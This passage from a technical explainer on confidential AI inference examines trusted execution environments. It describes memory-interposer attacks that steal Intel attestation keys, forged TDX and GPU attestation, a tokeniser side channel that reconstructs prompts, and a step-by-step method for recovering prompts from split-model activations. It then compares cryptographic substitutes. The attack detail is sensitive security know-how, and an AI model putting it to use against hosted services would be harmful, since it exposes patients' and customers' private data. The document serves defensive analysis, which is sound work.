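That puts its hardware closer to PCC on Google Cloud than to Google's TPUs. But *OTRO* describes only Meta's aim, and similar hardware does not make two services equally easy to verify. A WhatsApp user would need to know whether Meta publishes the programs and their measurements, and whether the phone checks those measurements itself. If Meta does the check instead, the user has to trust the result, as with Google's internal reference values.

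### Who the user has to trust

Apple kept the five requirements, the anonymous routing and much of the software design, but the companies behind the hardware and the relevant attacks changed.

| | PCC on Apple silicon | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Who makes the roots of trust | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
| Who runs the data centre | Apple | Google |
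| Where a hardware flaw could expose data | Apple's chips | TDX or NVIDIA's GPUs |

Which version is safer depends on the attacker. A user worried that Apple might forge evidence about its servers has a reason to prefer the rented machines, while one worried about attacks on TDX or a hostile host administrator has a reason to prefer Apple's. In both cases Apple writes the software on the phone that checks the attestation, so a user who distrusts Apple completely gets little assurance from either.

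Sandhu was also concerned that a government might order Google to do something Apple would fight in court. If the protections work, Google cannot hand over the doctor's email, because it never has the key. A government could instead order Google to change the host's software, but attestation should expose that. The government could also order Google to produce false evidence with its Titan chips, but for sensitive components Apple also requires evidence from a second company. That company could receive an order too, since Intel, NVIDIA, Google and Apple are all based in the United States.

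## Does the guarantee hold when the feature is present?

Apple asks for evidence from two companies because anyone who steals one chip's signing key can forge that chip's reports. In autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment took signing keys from Intel processors, including some with every security update installed. A protected server's guarantee therefore depends a good deal on who has physical access to the server.

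### Three attacks on a server's memory

While a model runs, part of the hospital's record sits in memory modules, which plug into slots near the processor. The processor encrypts everything it sends to them. All three attacks place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a module.

WireTap and TEE.fail, from overlapping teams led by Georgia Tech and Purdue University, use interposers that only read memory signals. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters the signals so that the attacker can reach protected parts of memory. Intel's newer servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

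| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The opened server, for less than 45 minutes | The key that signs Intel SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Reading and writing of memory that SGX protects; also breaks AMD's SEV |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The opened server, plus control of its operating system | Intel keys that vouch for both SGX and TDX; secret keys from inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine |

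The WireTap and TEE.fail costs come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and from *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), and the Battering RAM cost comes from KU Leuven. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup cost about $170,000, which made the threat easy to dismiss as a laboratory exercise. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy.

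*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports about 15. Either is short enough for a maintenance visit. One version of the equipment fits in a briefcase, and the attacker can take it away afterwards.

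### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Deterministic memory encryption makes all three attacks possible. Intel's servers encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and for a given key the ciphertext depends only on the data and its address. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires twice. AMD's servers also use deterministic encryption.

Suppose the hospital's program handles one patient after another and always puts the test result in the same block:

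| Patient | Result in the block | Ciphertext on the wires (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | 3FA1 |
| 2 | Negative | 3FA1 |
| 3 | Positive | C807 |
| 4 | Negative | 3FA1 |

An eavesdropper can't decrypt these values but can see that patient 3's result differs from the others. An eavesdropper who also knows patient 1's result can work out all four. If the processor mixed a fresh random number into each encryption, the four ciphertexts would all differ and wouldn't reveal which results match.

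A long free-text note reveals much less, because its blocks seldom repeat. Secret keys are more exposed. A program that signs a message often reads its key a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to pick an entry from a small table. Anyone who can recognise the entries by their ciphertext learns the bits. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key this way from a single signing operation.

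Deterministic encryption also lets an attacker put old data back. A ciphertext copied earlier still decrypts correctly at its original address, so without a further check the processor can't detect that the data is stale. WireTap, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), describes the two September attacks as complementary, with WireTap mainly breaking confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaking integrity.

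Intel documents these limits in a technical paper on its memory protection. It promises confidentiality, integrity and protection from replayed data against software attackers, but only "partial" confidentiality and no protection from replay against physical attackers. "Partial" means that the encryption works against someone who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who removes the memory modules, but not against someone who watches it change.

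Intel chose the weaker method because a server may have to encrypt a terabyte of memory, and randomised encryption adds a lot of overhead at that size. The first version of SGX, on PCs, used randomised encryption for a few hundred megabytes at most. The encryption circuits are fixed, and Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in low-level instructions) could alter them.

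One partial remedy is an optional integrity mode on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't stop an interposer that only reads memory traffic, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both processor families among those the new research applies to. Programmers can also store random values next to sensitive data. Adding them once only lengthens the list of ciphertexts an eavesdropper has to learn. Changing them at every write helps more but uses extra memory.

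### How researchers passed NVIDIA's check without a TEE

Normally, the processor's report and the GPU's report together show the hospital that its record will stay inside protected hardware. Chuang and colleagues produced a convincing pair of reports for a machine with no protection at all:

1. They extracted the key with which an Intel server certifies its own attestation keys. SGX and TDX both depend on it.
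2. They used it to certify an attestation key that they had made themselves, outside any enclave. With that key they could sign any TDX report they liked.
3. They took a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer. The report didn't identify the virtual machine that was using the GPU, so they could present it as their own.
4. They ran the work on an unprotected machine and showed the verifier both reports, which passed.

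The researchers demonstrated this with two applications built on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running programs in TDX virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a chat interface for a language model.

If the hospital used such a chat service, its software would check the signatures, the measurements and the nonce, and find nothing wrong. It would then encrypt the record with the public key in the report, for which the forger holds the private key. The summary would come back as usual. The hospital could not distinguish this server from one that has the feature, so even software that fails closed would send the record.

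NVIDIA's own isolation held. Nobody read an H100's protected memory, which sits inside the chip's package, out of reach of an interposer on a memory slot. The forgery worked because the hospital relies on the processor's report to learn which GPU its virtual machine is using. Some systems embed the GPU's report in the processor's, but that wouldn't have helped, because a forger with Intel's key can sign the combined report too. If the hospital required a second, independent root of trust, as Apple does, the forger would have to steal another key.

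According to Chuang and colleagues, a stolen key can also sign forged reports on any processor, even one without a TEE. Intel can revoke a key once it knows about the theft, but a careful thief gives Intel no reason to investigate. A hospital that uses only guarded data centres is therefore still vulnerable if its software accepts any valid Intel report, because a report forged elsewhere with a stolen key would also pass.

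Better protection for Intel's signing keys would not be enough. In a test on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private, the researchers took a secret key directly from the application's enclave, without attacking the attestation keys. They used it to get the master key for the whole network. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. Those processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but a probe on the wires can still read it.

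### What the chipmakers promise

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise for their TEEs. After the September attacks, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard catalogue number for a security flaw, and it kept that position after TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix. NVIDIA replied that physical controls, in addition to protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

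An Intel spokesman said that fully protecting memory against physical attack would significantly raise the cost of owning a server. Intel also tells anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the platform behind it is physically protected.

Many customers would not have learned this from the marketing. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* found that NVIDIA had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Anthropic had written that the enclave it was considering for chat sessions "includes protections against physical attacks". The article counted more than a dozen other organisations that had given confusing, misleading or false assurances. Meta told the article's author that WhatsApp's system has extra safeguards that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could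 extract secrets from the system's AMD processors.

Critics reply that excluding physical access removes the main reason to buy the feature. A hospital pays for a TEE so that it doesn't have to trust the company running the machine, and that company has physical access to the machine. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, concedes that the attacks need physical access but says this is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to stop. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, was surprised that Intel and AMD would declare physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point".

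The chipmakers' defence is that it is hard to get near a server in a large cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to bring the equipment in, attach it to a live server and leave, and several people would probably notice. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple in 2025. She thinks it was a mistake to promise customers that they could stop trusting the host at all. She believes that the technology makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to disclose customers' data, and that no such company would rob its customers when a single whistleblower could ruin it.

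This defence is persuasive against a burglar or a lone employee. TEE.fail requires both physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and a large cloud provider can give those powers to different people. A remote administrator has control of the operating system but no physical access, so the TEE still stops them from reading the hospital's record directly from memory.

The guarantee is much weaker against the company as a whole, which can send its own technician to its own server. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a motherboard, and adds that Battering RAM leaves no trace. It is also unclear whether a government could order a cloud company to attack its own TEEs. In a large cloud, "the operator cannot read your prompts" therefore holds for administrators who have only software access, but the hospital must trust the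 operator's guards and its interest in keeping customers to protect against anyone with access to the machine room.

The attacks also support ANSSI's advice not to rely on a TEE against physical attacks, even the basic ones that the Confidential Computing Consortium had counted as in scope, since putting a €50 board in a memory slot is fairly basic.

### Attacks that need no visit

Guards can't stop an attack that runs entirely in software. One example is the attack on TDX mentioned in connection with Apple's rented servers. It reconstructed users' prompts through a side channel, which is an indirect signal, such as timing, that reveals what a program is doing without revealing its data directly. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, carried out the attack on ordinary confidential virtual machines.

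The attack exploits the tokeniser, the program that splits a prompt into tokens. The tokeniser looks up each piece of text in a table, reading different places in memory for different words. The host can't read the table, but it can observe which places the tokeniser reads, because it shares the processor's cache with the virtual machine and manages the virtual machine's memory. The table's layout stays the same while the service runs, so each place corresponds to a known piece of text.

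This happens on the main processor before the GPU receives anything, so NVIDIA's confidential mode makes no difference. The researchers tested three generations of Intel's Xeon processors and found all of them affected. In November 2025 they warned Intel and the main companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The chipmakers exclude this kind of attack as well. According to *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent it by following Intel's advice on side channels, while AMD classes all the techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP. The specific methods depend on features of Intel's processors, though other researchers have shown cache attacks on AMD's. Hornetz and colleagues object that these exclusions leave the problem to application developers, who lack practical tools even to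 measure the leak.

Developers can close the leak by making the tokeniser's memory accesses look random regardless of the text. Hornetz and colleagues call the overhead of their version acceptable, since running the model still takes most of the time. But *OTRO* calls the approach impractical because even a tuned version made the tokeniser 19.3 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token.

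*OTRO* describes a method with less overhead, which works because the tokeniser never changes its table. The system keeps several copies of the table, each in a different random order, and uses the others for lookups while it reshuffles one. On a TDX machine with an H100, this added no delay to the first token for prompts of realistic length with Llama, Qwen and the larger of two Gemma models. The host can still see the prompt's length.

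Two providers could therefore rent identical servers in the same data centre and give the hospital different protection, depending on which tokeniser they run. Someone checking the attestation would notice the difference only if they had studied the measured software and knew to look for it.

A host can also attack a virtual machine through the data it supplies at start-up. In BadAML, an attack researchers presented in 2025, the host hides instructions in the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The operating system then runs these instructions with access to private memory. Measuring the tables at start-up can expose the change, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google had published no signed reference values for them. Without those values, a customer can't easily tell whether a table is malicious.

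### What patch status can show

Chipmakers can fix many flaws in TEEs, and attestation helps customers avoid machines without the fix. In August 2025, for example, Intel (2025) released microcode updates for a serious flaw that affected SGX and TDX on some Xeon 6 processors. Such flaws aren't rare. Google notes that it and Microsoft each reviewed TDX jointly with Intel, and that both reviews found several vulnerabilities.

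A verifier compares the firmware and microcode versions in the processor's report with the manufacturer's current list. Intel's best result is "UpToDate", and a machine that lacks a required update gets a lower result. The hospital's key server can then refuse the machine, or accept it for a short time while the provider installs the update.

But "UpToDate" means only that the machine has every available update. The server from which the TEE.fail researchers took Intel's key had this status, and it keeps it because no update can fix the memory encryption. One of the forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as "UpToDate", according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A verifier that compared measurements with expected values would have rejected that report, but the forgers could just as easily have copied the expected values.

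Verification can also fail on a GPU that nobody has attacked. NVIDIA describes a repair for H100-generation GPUs that permanently switches off faulty parts of their memory. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, which causes verification to fail with some older drivers. A hospital could therefore reject a sound GPU, as well as send a record to a forger.

### Four places to put the same server

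Standard attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so the hospital has to find that out separately. This is easier in some settings than in others.

| Setting | Who could attach a probe | Evidence of where the machine is | What the TEE adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The cloud's technicians, under guard | The cloud's own signature or register | Good protection from remote administrators and stolen accounts |
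| Small hosting firm | The firm's staff | Usually a contract or a visit | The same, if the firm's building and staff are trustworthy |
| Customer's own server room | The customer's staff | The customer can see it | Extra protection for the customer's data; little for a supplier's secrets if the customer is hostile |
| Open network | The machine's owner, at leisure | None, unless the network vets its members | Little against a determined owner |

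**Large cloud providers** differ in what they sign. Amazon signs the attestation for its Nitro system, and Microsoft has a chain of certificates showing that a virtual machine runs in Azure. For a long time, Google provided nothing similar for ordinary TDX virtual machines. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it at home on an Intel server and get a report that looked like one from Google's data centre. Customers can now tell the two apart by looking the machine up in Google's public register of its Intel hosts.

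**Small hosting firms** such as OVH and OpenMetal rent out whole servers with TDX. The customer avoids the large clouds' proprietary software, which makes the attestation simpler to check. But when the essay was written in 2026, neither firm signed a statement that it possessed a given processor. Such a firm may also be so small that one technician has both the key to the room and the administrator's password, which removes the separation of access that makes TEE.fail hard in a large cloud.

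Intel has designed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the essay, the tools for it had not yet shipped. An alliance called Proof of Cloud instead sends people to confirm which company holds each processor. With either method, the hospital learns whose building the server is in, but it still has to judge that company's locks and staff. It can also accept only listed processors in buildings it trusts, which blocks reports forged with a key from any other machine.

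In **the customer's own server room**, the answer depends on whose secret is at stake. A hospital that runs the model on its own premises has no outside operator to fear, and the TEE adds some protection if an intruder takes over an administrator's account. The company that licensed the model to the hospital is much more exposed, because the hospital's staff can work on the machine for as long as they like, with no guard to get past. If they extract the attestation key, they can use an unprotected machine to request the weights from the model owner's key server, which will receive a valid report. Moore warns that buyers who install such systems on their own premises may not realize that physical attacks are excluded.

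**Open networks** are the hardest case. Some blockchain projects let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, and their users rely on the TEE precisely because they don't know who owns the machines. The researchers showed that a dishonest member of BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month, could read confidential orders and trade ahead of them. (They used a copy of the system rather than the live network.)

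Adding more members makes such a network worse at keeping a shared secret. Suppose 50 strangers each hold a copy of a model's weights, and each has an independent 1% chance of attacking their own machine successfully. The chance that at least one of them gets the weights is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

A prompt that goes to only one of the 50 machines faces a 1% risk under the same assumptions, unless the attacker can draw traffic to their own machine.

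According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could join or added controls afterwards. Secret Network temporarily stopped accepting new members and kept a list of trusted machines. It later let machines hosted on Azure join without individual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are.

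## What can replace the hardware where it is absent?

If the hospital's region has no confidential GPUs, or the hospital no longer wants to use them because of the signing keys stolen in 2025, it can look for protection that works on ordinary chips. The options range from encryption that hides the record during the calculation to an auditor's report on the provider's staff. The hospital has to ask which promise each one restores: that the operator cannot read the prompts, that the host cannot copy the weights, or that customers can check which software is running.

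### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt. A toy version needs only long division. The hospital picks a secret number, 1,009, and hides two lab values, 12 and 30, by adding a random multiple of it to each:

12 + (57 × 1,009) = 57,525

30 + (83 × 1,009) = 83,777

The server has no access to 12 or 30. It adds the hidden values and returns 141,302. The hospital divides that by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 42, which is the correct sum. If the server multiplies the hidden values instead, the remainder is 360, the correct product.

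The toy scheme is easy to break, because anyone who learns that 57,525 stands for 12 can subtract 12 and look for the factors of the result. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to every encrypted value. These errors build up as the server calculates, so it must regularly run a slow step called bootstrapping to reset them (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026, *Cachemir*).

CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted language models, is also limited to simple arithmetic such as adding and multiplying. A language model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots, so the server replaces these with polynomials that approximate them over a limited range. Models occasionally produce values far larger than the rest, which widens the range the polynomials must cover and makes them longer. Park, Park and colleagues reduce this problem in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) by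 rotating the model's internal coordinates, which spreads one large value over many smaller ones.

Homomorphic encryption can keep the hospital's data private without special hardware, because the server computes on the data while it is still encrypted. It does little to protect the model's weights or to prove which model ran. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the server follows the protocol, and they let it hold the weights unencrypted, so a host could copy them. A dishonest provider could also run a cheaper model and return that model's encrypted answer.

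Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length, also on one H100. Eight RTX PRO 6000s took 21.6 seconds, only about four times as fast as one, because many steps must wait for earlier ones.

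Those times cover only reading the prompt. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token on a GPU, depending on the model and the length of the text so far. The fastest figure comes from conference slides by Park and colleagues on a later version of their system.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Time per token of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
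| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues, February 2026 | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Under 100 seconds |
| *ROSETTA*, September 2026 | GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B | GPU | 1.3–6.8 minutes |
| Park and colleagues, slides | Llama, 7 or 8 billion parameters | Eight RTX 5090s | 1 second |

A 200-token summary would take about three and a half minutes at one second per token, including 15 seconds for the prompt, and almost two hours at 33 seconds per token. The slides don't break down the faster figure, so the hospital should wait for a full account before planning around it.

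The encrypted prompt in these tests is also only 128 tokens long, or roughly a hundred words, while a patient's record may run to thousands. In January, Park and colleagues handled 4,096 tokens by encrypting only the last 128. This suits a customer who has a private question about public background material, but not the hospital, because the long part of its prompt is what it needs to keep secret.

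Some of the published times also leave out a step. According to *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), Cachemir and two similar systems do not choose the next token under encryption and feed it back to the model. The hospital's computer would have to decrypt each result, choose the token and send it back encrypted. That is tolerable for a hospital that stays online, but a server that handles this step too has much more work. With no optimisation, one H100 needed 4,668.5 seconds for each token from GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards.

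Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 20 projects that had run language models this way, none with more than 8 billion parameters. They estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference and call it impractical for many uses where a person is waiting for the answer. A hospital could still use it for short, highly sensitive questions that aren't urgent.

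### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits every secret number into shares and gives each share to a different server. Suppose the hospital wants two servers to add 42 and 30, and everyone keeps only the last three digits of any result. To split 42, the hospital draws a random number, 617, as the first share. The second share is 425, because 617 and 425 add up to 1,042, which ends in 042. The hospital splits 30 the same way.

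| | Server A | Server B | Last three digits of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 42 | 617 | 425 | 042 |
| Shares of 30 | 250 | 780 | 030 |
| Each server adds its own shares | 867 | 205 | 072 |

Neither server's column reveals anything about the secret on its own, because every number in it is equally likely whatever the secret is. The hospital adds the two results and gets 72. But if the servers combine their columns, they can read everything.

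The servers can add secret numbers without communicating, but to multiply two of them they must communicate and use random numbers that somebody prepared in advance. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses a fresh random mask for every number in the calculation. If two numbers shared a mask, anyone could subtract one masked number from the other and learn the difference between the real ones.

This traffic makes the method slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to gain assurance about AI services, reports that PUMA, the first such system to run a model with 7 billion parameters, takes about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 200-token summary would take about 17 hours. Most tests use models no larger than BERT, which has at most a few hundred million parameters. Ma and colleagues ran BERT and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the best comparable system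 and cut the traffic by 9 to 16%. These gains are useful but small compared with the slowdown.

Zama's *Inference* describes a related design in which the server does the large multiplications on encrypted data and the customer's computer does the steps in between. The two exchange about 18 MB per token for a model with 1 billion parameters. Summarizing a 1,000-token record in 200 tokens would therefore move nearly 22 GB.

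Multi-party computation can restore the first promise. It can also restore the second if the model owner splits the weights too, because no single host then ever holds the model. Homomorphic encryption, as Fan and colleagues use it, doesn't restore the second promise. With multi-party computation, both promises depend on the servers not colluding, and one government could order both companies to cooperate, as with Apple's two roots of trust. The usual versions also assume that every server follows the protocol, so they don't prove that the servers ran the right model.

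### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the statement is that a certain answer came from running a certain model on a certain prompt. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a fingerprint that identifies them without revealing them, and sends a proof with each answer. The hospital can then check the proof against the fingerprint.

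Such a proof restores the third promise, and it covers the calculation itself, whereas attestation only records which software a machine loaded. It also works on any chip, and a stolen Intel key would not help a provider forge one.

The proof doesn't hide the record from the provider, however, because whoever builds the proof has to run the model on the prompt. The name "zero-knowledge" makes this easy to miss, and Allen and colleagues point out that people in the blockchain business often use it for proofs that are only short and quick to check. The hospital should ask any company that advertises "zero-knowledge AI" what it hides and from whom.

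Proofs already work on much larger models than encrypted inference does. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's FlashProve, which proved one token from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters, in 58.8 seconds on an H100. The prompt was 1,024 tokens long, and checking the proof took about 21 seconds. If every token took as long, proving a 200-token summary would take more than three hours. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verification, reports that proofs used to be many orders of magnitude slower than inference, and that real-time proofs for the largest models are becoming plausible in the coming years. For now, a provider could prove a few tokens that the hospital picks at random, but proving every answer would be impractical.

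### Cheaper ways to check the model

Merbaum and colleagues' own system, Maverick, is much faster because it works only with models whose weights are public. In its check-only mode, the server runs the model and returns the results of its large multiplications along with the answer. The customer's computer repeats the small steps in between and checks the multiplications by sampling.

Maverick uses an error-correcting code to turn one wrong number into many, which makes errors easier to find by random checks. Without the code, if the server falsified one of the 16,384 numbers produced by a multiplication, a laptop checking 100 of them at random would have only a 0.6% chance of finding it. If a tenth of the coded values were wrong, 100 random checks would miss them all only about 0.003% of the time. The customer needs a coded version of the weights, which anyone can prepare in advance and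 anyone else can verify.

With this method, a laptop without a separate GPU received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU received 24 to 33. That is fast enough for conversation with a model neither machine could run itself. But the server can read the prompt, as in an ordinary AI service.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals randomly chosen parts of it. On Llama-2-7B, this cut the time to produce the evidence from minutes to milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker than that of a full proof, because a provider that cheats in a small part of the calculation may go undetected.

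All of these methods need the provider's cooperation. A customer without it can still run a statistical check by sending the same test prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model and comparing how often each answer comes up. Suppose the real model answers "yes" to a prompt 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute 50%. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points in 25 tries, but in 400 tries that gap would be about four times the normal random variation, which is strong evidence of a swap.

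A provider can make the swap much harder to detect by using the substitute for only a tenth of requests. The gap then shrinks to one percentage point, and the hospital would need about 40,000 tries for equally strong evidence. If the provider can recognise the test prompts, it can send those to the real model and pass every time. A new version of the serving software can also shift the answers slightly, so a failed test doesn't prove dishonesty. Statistical checks are cheap and work on models of any size, but they can't show who reads the prompts.

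### Scrambling the prompt

Some systems try to hide the prompt without the cost of full encryption. For instance, the hospital's computer could run the first few layers of the model and send the provider the resulting lists of numbers instead of the text. The lists look meaningless, but a provider with the same model can turn them back into words:

1. It runs every token in the vocabulary through the same layers and finds the one that produces the first list.
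2. It keeps that token, tries every possible second token after it, and compares the results with the second list.
3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering a 100-token prompt takes at most 3.2 million tries, which is little work for a GPU. Secretly shuffling the numbers in each list doesn't help much, because the attacker can cancel the shuffle by sorting both lists before comparing them. ArrowMatch exploited the same kind of leftover pattern in scrambled weights.

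More careful schemes can fail too. The system Slalom at the Carnival hides the input by adding masks built from reusable parts. Merbaum and colleagues found that one version can leak combinations of the input's values, although its designers had claimed it kept the input private.

Adding random noise is more principled, because the designer can calculate how much an observer could learn. *SpliTEE* (2026) adds noise to the data that a TEE sends to an ordinary GPU. The noise follows differential privacy, a standard that limits leakage with a number called epsilon. In the simplest form of the standard, an epsilon of 1 means that the observed data can change the odds on a secret by a factor of at most 2.7. *SpliTEE* sets epsilon for each token, and the epsilons add up when a secret is repeated. If a record mentions a diagnosis five times, with an epsilon of 1 for each mention, the limit rises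 to a factor of about 148. More noise would hide the diagnosis better but make the summary worse.

*SpliTEE* still needs a TEE on the main processor, so it replaces only the GPU's protection. The hospital should not treat scrambling or noise as equivalent to encryption, because an attacker can save prompts, as well as scrambled weights, and attack them later.

### Running the model on the hospital's own machines

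If the hospital runs the model itself, no outside operator sees the record, and the hospital chooses the software. This restores the first and third promises without cryptography. It gives up the second, because the hospital now holds the weights. The method therefore suits models whose weights are public or whose owner is willing to license a copy.

The cost depends on the size of the model. Merbaum and colleagues cite an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for the GPUs needed to run Kimi K3, a leading model with public weights. They also tried Qwen3-32B on a laptop with 30 GB of memory, but the model didn't fit, and a 128-token answer took close to an hour. Models with 8 billion parameters fit comfortably on a desktop with a good graphics card, though they may write worse summaries than the largest models.

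The case for homomorphic encryption is weaker when anyone can download the model's weights, as they can for Llama-3-8B, the model used in most of the recent records. A hospital that could afford time on eight GPUs to run that model under encryption could run it much faster on one GPU of its own. Encrypted inference makes more sense for a small model that its owner refuses to share, or for a customer who cannot keep a machine secure.

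### Restricting and auditing the provider's staff

The cheapest substitute leaves a customer's data readable on the provider's machines but limits who can access it. A provider might require two employees to approve any access, and keep a log that administrators cannot edit. Amazon's Nitro system goes further by giving Amazon staff no way to log in. These limits don't slow the model down, and they work with models of any size.

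Software can also protect customers from one another. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why this is necessary in *Here is a GIFT*. They used a known flaw in an older version of the serving program vLLM to make the GPU read the wrong customer's stored data. When two test users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model at the same time, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

The serving program decides when and where to process each prompt but does not need to read it, so GIFT encrypts each customer's data with a separate key before the program handles it. A small monitor of about 5,600 lines of code decrypts the data just before it goes to the GPU, tracks whose data is where, and blocks any calculation that would mix two customers' data. GIFT reduced throughput by about 4%.

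GIFT trusts the operating system and the hypervisor, both of which the provider controls, so it would stop Bob, or a hacker who had taken over vLLM, but not the provider. To guard against the provider, Shi and colleagues had to bring back the missing hardware, putting the monitor in a TEE and using NVIDIA's confidential mode. This raised the loss to as much as 10.7%.

Audits give the hospital some evidence that the limits exist. An auditor can read the access rules, test the controls and examine the logs. But the report covers a past period, as Ernst & Young's did for Apple, and a provider's senior managers can change the rules after the auditor leaves.

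### Using cryptography and TEEs together

*OTRO* considers TEEs the most practical option for confidential inference today. But TEEs have failed in ways that cryptography can address. The two can also be combined, because homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation usually assume that the servers follow the protocol, and a TEE's attestation can provide evidence that they do.

Cryptography can also close a particular leak in a TEE. *OTRO* does this for the tokeniser, and it adds little overhead because it protects only the tokeniser's lookups and leaves the model to run at full speed inside the TEE.

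A third possibility is to make a few protected GPUs do the work of many. In Maverick's privacy mode, a GPU inside a TEE hands its multiplications to ordinary GPUs and hides the inputs with masks. Suppose it needs to multiply a private 5 by a public weight of 7:

1. It adds a random mask, 20, and sends 25.
2. The ordinary GPU multiplies by 7 and returns 175.
3. The trusted GPU subtracts 7 × 20 = 140 and gets 35, the correct answer.

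Calculating 7 × 20 would normally be as much work as calculating 7 × 5, so nothing would be gained. Maverick builds each mask from a few pieces whose products it has already calculated, so the subtraction takes little computation. With Qwen2.5-72B, the trusted side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, excluding mask preparation. A rival system, MOSAIC, took 43 milliseconds including mask preparation, and it also hides the weights from the ordinary GPUs, which Maverick does not. Every multiplication needs a round trip between the machines, so the method would be slow if they were far apart, such as in a hospital and a distant data centre.

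This could be the most useful of the combinations for a provider with a few confidential GPUs and many older ones, but it adds capacity without adding security. The trusted GPU has access to the whole prompt, so an attacker who breaks its TEE does too.

To gain security as well, the hospital needs two protections that an attacker must defeat separately. Two companies could each hold one share of the record, one in an Intel TEE and the other in an AMD TEE. If each TEE had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 0.01%. Multi-party computation would still be slow, so this is not yet practical for a large model.

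### Which substitute restores which promise

The last column gives the position in December 2026.

| Substitute | Operator cannot read prompts | Host cannot copy weights | Customer can check what runs | Usable today for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | No | No | Small models, short prompts |
| Multi-party computation | Yes, if the servers don't collude | Yes, if the owner splits the weights too | No | Very small models |
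| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | No | Yes | Large models, as spot checks |
| Maverick, check-only mode | No | No; weights are public | Yes | Large models |
| Statistical checks | No | No | Partly | Any model with a trusted copy to compare |
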